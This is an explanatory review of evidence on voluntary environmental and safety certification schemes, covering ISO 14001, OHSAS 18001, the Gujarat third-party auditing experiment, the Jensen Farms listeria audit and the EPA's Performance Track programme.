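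The two papers study much the same population of plants, so neither independently confirms the other. Only about 4% of the facilities in the compliance study were certified. Companies that adopted the standard in its first few years may have taken it more seriously than those that adopted it once it had become routine.

*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020), however, lists several teams that doubted whether such systems help facilities regulate themselves, including King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005). It also notes that the vast majority of facilities with an environmental management system never have it certified by a third party. Comparing certified and uncertified plants will therefore often mean comparing two plants that both have a system, one of which has paid for an audit. If the system itself improves environmental performance,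 this comparison will miss much of the improvement.

*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 papers published between 1996 and 2015. The papers were favourable overall, but the reviewers criticised them for having such similar aims and methods that they tended to produce predictable and optimistic results. They also noted that the research focused on positive aspects and on a few countries that do not represent where certified companies are. Most of this research relies on questionnaires to managers, who have an obvious reason to say that a certificate they paid for was worth the money.

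Aravind and Christmann (2011) looked for decoupling among certified plants. They found that environmental performance depended on how well a plant had implemented ISO 14001. According to Ferrón Vílchez (2016), they found that plants that implemented it poorly did no better than plants without it. Certified plants can still do better on average. If half of them cut their emissions by an extra 10% and the other half make no extra cut, the average extra cut is 5%, but an outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell which half a plant belongs to.

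Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite further research, including earlier work by Boiral, which concluded that companies adopt ISO 14001 mainly to gain legitimacy with outsiders. On this view, adoption can be largely ceremonial. But a company's motive doesn't determine the effect of adoption, since a firm that wanted only the certificate may still find a leaking valve when it prepares for the audit.

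### OHSAS 18001 and injuries

The evidence on injuries is better, because some countries have registers that cover both certified and uncertified workplaces. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined certification records with workplace injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. Ten certification bodies supplied the names and dates for just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA. The main comparison uses only roughly 300 certified establishments, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, probably because the Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year.

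The 2021 working paper found a selection effect: workplaces with fewer injuries and illnesses were more likely to become certified. According to LRQA's account of the paper, each additional injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of obtaining certification in the next two years by 21%, and each case serious enough to keep someone off work lowered them by 36%. If the 21% reductions multiply, a workplace with three more injuries than an otherwise similar one had about half the odds of becoming certified.

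To estimate the programme effect, Viswanathan and colleagues matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injuries changed. Certification reduced the total number of cases by 20%. This figure excludes the lower injury rate that certified workplaces already had before they joined.

Which of the two effects matters depends on how the certificate is used. A customer who wants a safe supplier benefits from both. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors could also use the selection effect to help identify safer sites. But a government that pays companies to seek certification benefits only from the programme effect.

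Because the estimate relies on matching, something the records don't show, such as a change of manager, could explain both the certificate and the fall in injuries. The certification bodies that supplied the records also sell certification, although the injury figures came from a survey that employers must answer by law. One observational study can't prove the benefits conclusively, although BSI, which sells such certificates, told its customers that the research had done so. A larger observational study in Denmark found something different.

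Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that became certified with 12,297 that did not. The workplaces that became certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and a 15% lower risk three years after it. Almost all of the difference existed before certification. The overall risk of reportable accidents didn't fall afterwards either.

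Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. Safer workplaces may have chosen to seek certification, or workplaces may have become safer while they prepared for it. In the second case the scheme changed practice, but a study that measures change only from the date of certification would count the improvement as a selection effect. Accident records from well before each company decided to apply would help distinguish the two explanations.

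Madsen and colleagues note that Denmark exempted certified workplaces from visits by the labour inspectorate and put a "smiley" beside their names on its website. Certified workplaces therefore had audits instead of these inspections. If inspections prevent accidents, the flat result could mean that the audits prevented roughly as many as the missing inspections would have. It could also mean that neither made much difference.

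In a national survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in dangerous sectors, the opposite of the American pattern. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, a difference small enough to be chance. Fatal accidents were significantly more frequent in certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05. The comparison did not match firms by how dangerous their work was, so the higher death rate cannot be blamed on certification. But the results do show that customers could not assume a certified Spanish firm was safe.

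The newer standard, ISO 45001, has less evidence behind it. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, matched certified and uncertified workplaces in a 2021 Korean survey. The certified workplaces had internal arrangements more favourable to safety but did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths. The standard was only three years old at the time, and a survey from a single year cannot show whether workplaces improved.

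### What the Canadian schemes add

Several Canadian provinces run a similar scheme with a financial reward, the Certificate of Recognition (COR). An employer that sets up a safety management system and passes an audit can pay lower premiums for workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance against injuries at work. In British Columbia the rebate is 10% of the base premium, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*.

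Insurance claims give researchers data on every insured firm. McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program*, compared 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 similar firms between 2000 and 2015. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones between 2009 and 2020. The table shows their results alongside the American ones. Each figure is the reduction among certified firms beyond the reduction in the comparison group.

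| Study | Injuries that kept someone off work | Other injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, United States | 19% (working paper) | 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties |
| McLeod and Macpherson, Alberta | 14% | 3% for all disabling injuries |
| Macpherson and McLeod, Ontario | 28% | 20% for high-impact injuries, none for injuries without lost time |

In Alberta, disabling injuries include those after which a worker stays on with lighter duties. If an employer brings an injured worker back the next morning to answer the telephone, it avoids recording a lost-time injury, but the injury still counts as disabling. A 14% fall in lost-time injuries alongside a 3% fall in disabling injuries is what one would expect if much of the change came from bringing injured workers back sooner, which may be good for them but doesn't prevent accidents.

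Reclassification explains the results less well in the United States and Ontario. In the United States, cases with restricted duties also fell, when they should have risen if employers had merely moved people into that category. In Ontario, high-impact injuries fell by a fifth, and serious injuries are harder to reclassify. But the Ontario benefit was confined to construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that unmeasured selection may explain some of it.

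A second Ontario scheme had weaker results. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months, through the COVID-19 pandemic, and found only limited evidence of an overall reduction in injuries. Excluding COVID-19 claims, lost-time injuries fell by 19% more in participating manufacturers than in similar firms. There was no apparent benefit in construction, the one sector where the Certificate of Recognition had worked.

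### Why some certified companies change more than others

The effect of certification may depend partly on what the law already requires. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* examined ISO 9001, a related standard for product quality, in 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A country with 10% more certificates had about 0.4% fewer workplace injuries, and the link was stronger where the law protected workers poorly. An audit can add more where inspectors have not already made companies install protections such as guard rails. National totals are weak evidence on this question, though, because growing export industries could bring a country both more certificates and safer factories.

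The effect of customer pressure depends on what customers check. In some Canadian sectors, certified firms get preference when they bid for contracts (Institute for Work & Health, *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*, 2019). A customer that asks only for the certificate makes certification more valuable without making it more likely that a firm complying only on paper is caught, so it mainly attracts more members. A customer that also visits the site or asks for injury figures makes neglect riskier. This difference might explain why certification attracted safer workplaces in the United States and firms in dangerous sectors in Spain, but none of these studies measured customer pressure directly.

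The effect of certification may also depend on the kind of work. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety performance improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. Written procedures probably help most in such plants, where no single worker can see the whole process. Lo and colleagues measured safety by rule violations, as Madsen and colleagues point out, so the finding may not carry over to injuries.

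The clearest evidence on depth of use comes from audit scores in British Columbia's construction industry. A firm needs 80% to pass. Firms that scored between 96% and 100% had consistently different injury rates from those that only just passed, and six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference. The most important were how a firm investigated and reported incidents and how it assessed and controlled hazards. This doesn't prove that raising a score prevents injuries, because firms that were already safer may score higher. But the scores evidently reflect real differences in safety, and an outsider who learns only that a firm passed misses most of that information.

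## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the Jensen Farms audit

Companies hire their own ISO 14001 auditors, so a strict auditor may lose a client to a more lenient one. The studies of certification compared injuries or emissions across workplaces but did not check whether auditors accurately reported what they saw.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors of a random group of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones. The law required these factories to be audited, so the experiment is evidence about how to run audits, not about whether companies behave better when they volunteer.

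### Audits in Gujarat before the reform

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to have failed to enforce pollution limits. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

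The rules required audit teams to have scientific and engineering degrees and to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, the prices suggest that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

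To find out how inaccurate the audits were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met it, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit.

The engineers did not find the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit. They would have found it if factories had been spending just enough on filters to pass. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor could save money by writing down a number slightly under the limit instead of measuring and documenting a very low one.

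### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest stayed with the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
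2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

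The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year, using readings of eight air and water pollutants. The figures for the new system combine several of the study's estimates, so they are approximate.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

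False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If no auditor reported a breach that wasn't there, these figures imply that auditors disclosed about 35% of the readings over the limit under the old system and 86% under the new one. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, that corresponds to a large increase in p, the chance of detection.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came from how the new system treated auditors, rather than from more honest firms signing up for it. But some false reporting continued. For soot and dust, auditors in the new system put 39% of factories just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

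### How much the pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The regulator's records suggest that these factories cut their pollution because they faced harsher penalties. When inspectors found a factory less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For factories at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. In the model's terms, accurate reports raised detection for both groups, but the penalty F was large only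 for the extreme polluters.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from several factories in the old system, and capping the most extreme values shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had a record of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. The reduction is also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among factories that filed an audit report. The researchers say this is because the dirtiest factories in the old system often filed nothing, so leaving out non-filers removes the factories with the most to clean up.

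They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, that the cleaner air and water was worth $7,300.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor who receives a higher fee can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Without random assignment, an auditor whose work is rechecked still benefits from being known as lenient, because factories will hire him again. And a randomly assigned auditor may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

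Two findings give some idea of the separate effects. When auditors in the new system began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling until then. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after engineers rechecked one of the factories those auditors had covered, presumably because they realised their work could be checked again.

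The experiment does not show that any one of these changes, such as assigning the auditors, would work alone. The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they were checking. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in financial auditing might need to last several years, because it takes time to learn a client's books.

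### Why extra inspections achieved less

In a second experiment run at the same time, the team tested the alternative of sending more government inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate for a group of factories, with the extra visits assigned at random, raised compliance only slightly.

In their 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the extra inspections succeeded by the usual administrative measures: factories in the group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit, and those were the factories it punished severely. The average inspection in this group therefore cost factories about half as much as an ordinary one.

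The regulator's staff already chose which factories to inspect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Their model of the regulator's behaviour implies that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. But officials had poor information about which factories polluted most. The audit reform gave them better readings from all kinds of factories, including the worst polluters, whereas most of the extra inspections went to factories where the regulator would have responded only mildly to a violation.

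When a scheme offers members fewer inspections, dropping random visits to ordinary factories may do the public little harm, but dropping visits to factories that officials had singled out could do much more.

### The Jensen Farms audit

In the food industry, manufacturers, retailers and restaurants often require their suppliers to obtain certification from a private auditor, whom the supplier pays (Lytton and McAllister, 2014, *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*). Suppliers want the cheapest certification they can get, so an auditor who wants their business has a reason to be less rigorous. Lytton and McAllister argue that this leads some auditors to probe less and to judge risks in the supplier's favour.

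Jensen Farms, a family business in Granada, Colorado, grew and packed cantaloupes. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), a large retailer gave the farm's distributor, Frontera Produce, a list of about ten acceptable auditors. The farm hired Primus Labs from this list. Primus, one of the largest food safety auditors in the country, subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety. KUNC's *Little Accountability In Food Safety Audits* (2012) notes that producers such as Jensen Farms pay for the audits that retailers require.

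On 25 July 2011, an auditor spent about four hours at the packing shed and gave it 96%, a "superior" rating. Late that summer, people who had eaten the farm's melons began getting sick with listeria, a bacterial infection. By January 2012, the committee's staff had counted 146 infections in 28 states, 30 deaths and one miscarriage. *Challenges to Third-Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* (Lin, 2013) gives a later figure of 33 deaths.

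When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the farm on 10 September, it took 39 samples around the building and found listeria in 13. The audit had not included such tests. According to barfblog's *Hairnets and pole barns*, Primus later said in court documents that nobody had hired it to do microbial testing.

The auditor noticed one probable cause of the contamination. He wrote on the front page of his report that the farm added no disinfectant to the water it washed the melons in, but he deducted no points for it. Under Primus's policy, auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations, and the FDA had no specific regulations for processing cantaloupes. It had published draft guidance in 2009, and FDA officials told the committee's staff that following its guidance would probably have prevented the outbreak. Jerry Walzel, the president of Bio Food Safety, told the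 staff that "guidelines are opinions". The auditor also recorded three "major deficiencies", including a lack of hot water for hand washing, but the farm scored 96%.

Another probable cause was hard-to-clean equipment, which the farm's owners said they bought because of the previous year's audit. Walzel had carried out that audit, giving the farm 95%, and had also worked for the farm as a consultant. The owners said he warned them that their water-cooling machine could spread contamination and suggested that they consider replacing it. They bought second-hand machinery that had been used for potatoes, and stopped adding chlorine to the water. Walzel told investigators he couldn't remember whether he had given any advice. An FDA official and former food safety auditor said that an auditor who gives such advice has an inherent conflict of interest.

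The Jensen Farms audit is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment about the effect of who pays the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, whereas the auditor at Jensen Farms recorded the missing disinfectant and followed scoring rules that did not penalize it. An auditor chosen at random and paid by somebody else would probably have given a similar score with the same checklist. Competition for clients may explain why the checklist required so little, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee did not establish that. Primus's president said his company's job was to check clients against the industry's baseline standards, and that it lacked the expertise to decide which better practices to promote.

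Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.7% of the results in 2010 were passes. Perhaps most of its clients were safe, but a buyer learned very little from hearing that a supplier had passed. Frontera's managers could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower that had passed to fix something.

After the outbreak, many large retailers began testing cantaloupes for listeria and other pathogens, and Primus told the committee's staff that buyers would require auditors to take swabs inside food plants. These changes dealt with what had gone untested but didn't change who paid the auditors.

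### When reputation restrains an auditor

Auditors respond that they sell credibility and would ruin their business by vouching for unsafe clients. This gives them a good reason to be honest if the people who choose them want strict auditors and can tell which ones are strict. Many factories in Gujarat wanted a report that said they had passed, so a reputation for leniency was worth money.

Some auditors there did perform well. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) suggest that these auditors stayed in business because a trusted auditor's report protected certain clients from the regulator's scrutiny. Factories with better auditors received fewer costly penalties, though those factories may simply have been cleaner. The better auditors also appear to have earned more, but the estimates of their pay are imprecise. If Duflo and colleagues are right, reputation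 can keep a few strict auditors in business, but it doesn't stop other factories from hiring lenient ones.

An auditor with few competitors should find it easier to refuse a client who wants a favourable report. In their study of the audit reform, Duflo and colleagues accept that markets with few auditors give better incentives, but note that the American experience suggests these incentives are not enough without oversight. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

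Reputation also depends on outsiders discovering bad audits. A dirty packing shed may operate for years without causing an outbreak that anyone traces back to it. Even a notorious failure may not drive an auditor out of the market. Primus was still finding clients two years after Jensen Farms. Food Safety News' *Auditor of Farm Behind Cantaloupe Outbreak Approved Shipper in Trader Joe's Outbreak* (2014) reports that in August 2013 Primus gave a California farm business a score above 95%. Two months later, at least 33 people fell ill in an E. coli outbreak, most likely from romaine lettuce that the business had distributed. This doesn't show that Primus had been careless again, because a farm can become contaminated after a sound audit.

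Lawsuits can make a bad audit more expensive for the auditor. The farm's owners, who pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges, sued Primus for negligence, and the retailer Kroger brought a claim against it over the death of a Colorado man. Primus argued that buyers would have sold the melons whatever score it gave. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* argues for holding auditors liable. Liability would give an auditor a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer otherwise, though a court would still have to decide whether following a weak checklist is negligent.

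Retailers could do more without waiting for the courts. Suppliers commission private food audits because the major retailers insist on proof of safety, and these audits may match or outnumber government inspections, according to Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits* (2014). A large retailer could choose and pay the auditor itself, then send someone else to repeat some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

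## Rewards for good environmental standing: EPA's Performance Track

The EPA told companies that joining the 33/50 Program would bring no relief from enforcement, although members ended up with fewer inspections. In 2000 it began openly offering such relief through the National Environmental Performance Track, which gave facilities in good standing public praise, lighter paperwork and a low priority for routine inspections. In return, they had to have a clean legal record and promise to do more than the law required. The EPA called this its "flagship" voluntary programme, and closed it in 2009. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) used research partly funded by the EPA to examine how the programme had worked.

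The EPA had set out the theory in 1999. The agency described companies as falling along a bell curve, with a few leaders at one end, a few laggards at the other and most firms in the middle, obeying the law but doing little more. It expected that rewarding the leaders would lead them to improve further, let inspectors concentrate on the laggards and give firms in the middle a reason to catch up.

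This required some way of recognising a leader. Ira Leighton, who oversaw an earlier trial in New England, said that people at the agency would give "ten different views" of what a good performer looked like. The EPA planned an ordinary tier and a more demanding one for Performance Track, but the upper tier never opened. Officials couldn't decide what to require for it, and some worried that opening it would imply that existing members, whom the EPA already called top performers, were not at the top.

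### What a facility had to do

Any site could apply, whatever its size or industry, including government offices. It had to show four things:

1. An environmental management system. Facilities could audit their own system until 2004, when the EPA began to require an independent audit.
2. A record of obeying environmental law, with no criminal conviction in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three.
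3. Past improvement on at least two environmental measures, and commitments to improve on at least four more, beyond what the law required. Small sites needed half as many.
4. Regular communication with the local community about its environmental activities.

Each facility chose its own goals from categories such as energy use, waste, air emissions and noise. The EPA said the goals should be "significant" but did not define how ambitious they had to be.

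The application was 29 pages long and came with more than 50 pages of instructions. A contractor checked it for gaps and errors, and EPA staff searched enforcement databases and consulted the Department of Justice, but nobody visited the site before admission. If an application fell short, the EPA helped the facility correct it, often more than once.

Members reported on their progress every year and had to reapply every three years with new goals. The EPA did not expect them to meet every goal, but warned that it could remove members that made no progress. It made about 250 site visits over the life of the program, reaching less than a third of the facilities it admitted.

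Officials visited 24 members in 2003 and found that 15 had substandard management systems, although all of them had described adequate systems in their applications. The EPA asked facilities to withdraw and introduced the independent audit, and such problems then became less common.

### What members received

The most visible reward was praise. The EPA named members on its website and in press releases, wrote to their elected representatives, and let them fly a Performance Track flag. The agency also persuaded some investment advisers to count membership when they rated companies. Members could meet senior EPA officials and share their experiences with each other at an annual conference.

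The low inspection priority applied only to routine visits, which the EPA makes without a specific reason to suspect a violation. Members that produced large amounts of hazardous waste could store it on site for two or sometimes three times as long as other companies. Members could also inspect some of their own equipment less often, report on air pollution less often and renew water permits faster.

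Many of these benefits depended on the states, which do most of the day-to-day enforcement of federal environmental law. By September 2006, only 15 states had agreed to make members a low priority for state inspections, and three of those limited the benefit to facilities in a similar state scheme. States had a reason not to agree, because the EPA judged them partly by how many inspections they carried out.

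The regulatory benefits were worth very little money to a factory. In 2004 the EPA estimated that they would save members about $700,000 in total over three years. With roughly 300 members at the time, that was less than $800 each per year. Coglianese and Nash put the average at $1,350. In a survey the EPA commissioned in 2006, members ranked regulatory incentives last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

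### Who joined

Over the life of the scheme, the EPA received 1,044 applications and admitted 783 facilities, or 75%. A compliance problem was the most common recorded reason for not admitting a facility, though the EPA recorded no reason in about a third of these cases.

The first round brought in 227 members. Membership then grew by about 40 a year on average, reaching 547 facilities by the end. Five organisations accounted for 142 of these: the US Postal Service (37), Johnson & Johnson (36), Forever Resorts (28), Covanta Energy (21) and 3M (20). In 2005, about half of the members held no major environmental permit. Promising fewer routine inspections to facilities such as post offices gives them little benefit and poses little risk to the public.

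The other 236 facilities left the program, 154 of them voluntarily. The EPA asked the remaining 82 to leave or did not renew their membership. In an earlier count of 49 facilities that the EPA had asked to leave, the most common reason was failure to submit the annual report. Deficient management systems came second, ahead of violations of the law and problems with the promised improvements.

### Whether the EPA found the best performers

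The application form collected information only about the applicant, so the EPA could not tell whether a member was cleaner than similar plants that had never applied. By one measure, the EPA did tend to admit the cleaner applicants. In two of three versions of the analysis, the plants it admitted reported an average of about three million pounds less in releases to the Toxics Release Inventory than the applicants it did not admit. But the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in risk-weighted releases or water discharges.

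In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, roughly compared a random sample of members with their industry averages. According to Coglianese and Nash, 22 of 27 members released less toxic pollution than average, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records. The EPA took this as confirmation that members led their peers.

Polluting less than average is a low bar when a few plants do most of the polluting. If nine plants release 10 tonnes each and a tenth releases 200, the average is 29 tonnes and nine of the ten plants are below it. The compliance figures are more troubling, because 13 of the 35 members had more problems than the average firm in their industry, yet all of them qualified for fewer routine inspections.

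The Inspector General also found that only two of 30 facilities had met all of their commitments over a three-year cycle. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were "stretch goals" and that the facilities had met more than half of their individual commitments. These findings are compatible, because if each facility had four unrelated goals and an even chance of meeting each one, about two in 30 would meet all four.

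A consultancy working with Coglianese and Nash ranked 129 members against all other plants in the federal register by the health risk from their toxic releases. Nearly two thirds of them fell in the riskier half. The ranking doesn't adjust for a plant's output, and plants with more people living nearby score worse, so the result doesn't show that members were badly run. But it also doesn't support the EPA's description of them as top performers.

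### What set members apart

To find out why facilities joined, Coglianese, Nash and a colleague compared five members with five similar plants that had never applied. They matched each pair by industry, number of employees, compliance history and surrounding community, then interviewed the environmental manager at each plant. All ten plants had clean recent records, and nine had cut their toxic releases.

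The managers described similar pressures from regulators and neighbours but different attitudes inside their companies. Managers at member plants had bosses who supported joining, and several called it an easy decision because they already did most of what the scheme required, which suggests a selection effect. They spoke of membership as advertising and expected good relations with regulators to help if a minor violation was discovered. Managers at the other plants thought joining would distract them from running the business. They wanted clear minimum standards from the government and had little interest in partnering with it.

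In The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, Coglianese and Nash call Performance Track's members "organizational extroverts". To test the idea, they surveyed more than 3,300 facilities, including every applicant to the program, and received 678 replies. The table gives average ratings in all but the last two rows, and a higher rating means more.

| | Performance Track applicants | Other facilities |
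|---|---|---|
| Support from top management for voluntary programmes | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| How often the facility seeks the views of community or environmental groups | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Importance of recognition as a top performer | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Importance of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Own environmental performance compared with others | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Areas in which the facility goes beyond the law, out of nine | 4.7 | 3.4 |
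| Active in another voluntary programme | 75% | 31% |

Applicants cared more than other facilities about recognition, but no more about escaping inspections. They were also less concerned about the time paperwork would take.

The evidence that members differed in outreach is stronger than the evidence that they did not differ in environmental performance. Because the researchers matched the ten plants on compliance history, the case studies could not show whether members generally had better compliance records. In the survey, applicants did report going beyond the law in more areas. That could reflect real effort, or managers who value recognition could be more likely to give that answer. Some of the gap in outreach may also reflect the kind of organisation that applied, since the applicants included post offices and other government sites, while the comparison group came from four manufacturing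 sectors.

### The participation paradox

EPA officials wanted many more members and tried to attract them with larger rewards. Coglianese and Nash argue that this was unlikely to work because of the participation paradox, the tendency for the most rewarding schemes to have the fewest members.

The paradox arises because rewarding the wrong company is politically risky. If the EPA exempts a plant from a rule and the plant turns out to be a heavy polluter, officials have to answer to Congress and environmental groups. So when they increase the reward, they also make the program harder to enter by asking for more evidence or adding more checks. Officials regard even a small exemption as a major concession because it gives up legal authority, while a plant manager may see it as a minor saving that does not cover the extra cost of applying. Fewer plants then join, even though the reward has grown.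 In the earlier model, the agency raises both the reward B and the cost of documents d, but d rises by more.

In 2005, the EPA asked for comments on a proposal to give Performance Track members larger benefits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to reducing the monitoring and oversight of members. Another group, the Environmental Integrity Project, reported that 14 members appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times each in three years. Both groups said the entry criteria were too weak to justify the rewards. The most notable new benefit the EPA then approved let some members inspect their hazardous waste tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly.

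Coglianese and Nash compare Performance Track with two other EPA schemes, one much easier to join and the other much harder.

| Scheme | What joining took | Official reward | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A letter promising some reduction in the listed chemicals | A certificate and public recognition | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | A 29-page application, a management system and a compliance check | Recognition, low inspection priority and lighter paperwork | 547 facilities at the end |
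| Project XL | A negotiated agreement, followed by a regulation written for the site | Exemption from almost any environmental rule | About 50 |

In Project XL, which began in 1995, a company had to negotiate its exemption with regulators and community groups, and the EPA could reject the result even after everyone else had agreed. The computer chip maker Intel needed 100 meetings of four to six hours each to reach its agreement. The EPA stopped taking applications in 2003.

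The same pattern appeared when Coglianese and Nash scored 29 of the EPA's partnership schemes on their benefits and the strictness of their entry requirements. SunWise, which sent members information about sun protection, had about 13,000 members, while Sustainable Futures, which offered chemical companies faster regulatory review after days of training, had eight.

These two schemes also drew on very different pools of potential members. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that they could not account for how many organisations were eligible or how hard the EPA had recruited. State schemes with several tiers make a fairer comparison, because facilities in the same state can choose between tiers. Wisconsin had 82 members in its least demanding tier and six in its most demanding one. But some facilities may have stayed in the lower tier because they could not qualify for the higher one, rather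 than because they thought it wasn't worthwhile.

The 33/50 Program may be a partial exception, because its members received fewer inspections even though the program was easy to join. But that benefit was unofficial, so critics had less reason to demand stricter conditions.

A scheme can succeed with few members, but low membership was a serious problem for Performance Track because the EPA had promised to improve environmental performance across the whole range of facilities. More than half of the non-members who answered the survey had never heard of the scheme.

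### The case for the scheme

In its final report, the EPA credited members with cutting water use by 2.87 billion gallons and hazardous waste by 68,146 tons, and with conserving 24,864 acres of land. Many of the improvements were in areas that regulation did not cover. Daniel Fiorino, who directed the scheme, argued that facilities with strong compliance records, sound management systems and results that exceeded legal requirements did not need the same oversight as others.

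Members seemed satisfied with the program. In the 2006 survey, which 76% of members answered, most respondents said that membership was worth at least what it cost them. After the EPA withdrew, some members joined state agency officials to form a private body, the Stewardship Action Council, and continue the work.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, assessed the scheme for the EPA in 2010 and attributed part of its trouble to the lack of an upper tier. With only one group of members, the EPA could not give larger rewards for better performance, so a facility earned its benefits by being admitted. RAND also said that vague membership criteria had led to complaints to the EPA about undeserving members. If RAND is right, a better-designed scheme might have worked, although the participation paradox implies that a demanding upper tier would have attracted few members.

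The savings that members reported may all be real, but that would not show that the programme caused them. As The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* points out, the EPA never collected data on trends in emissions and resource use at non-members, so it could not tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Some of it probably would have, because about 86% of the commitments in one annual report concerned waste, energy, water, materials or air emissions, and improvements in most of these areas can save a company money.

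Critics also lack the data to show that the scheme changed nothing. Coglianese and Nash studied which facilities joined and how they differed from others, but did not estimate how much joining changed their pollution or measure whether members became more careless once they expected fewer inspections. Three of the five member plants in their case studies were inspected in 2003 or 2004 anyway, so the reward may have changed inspectors' behaviour less than its description suggests.

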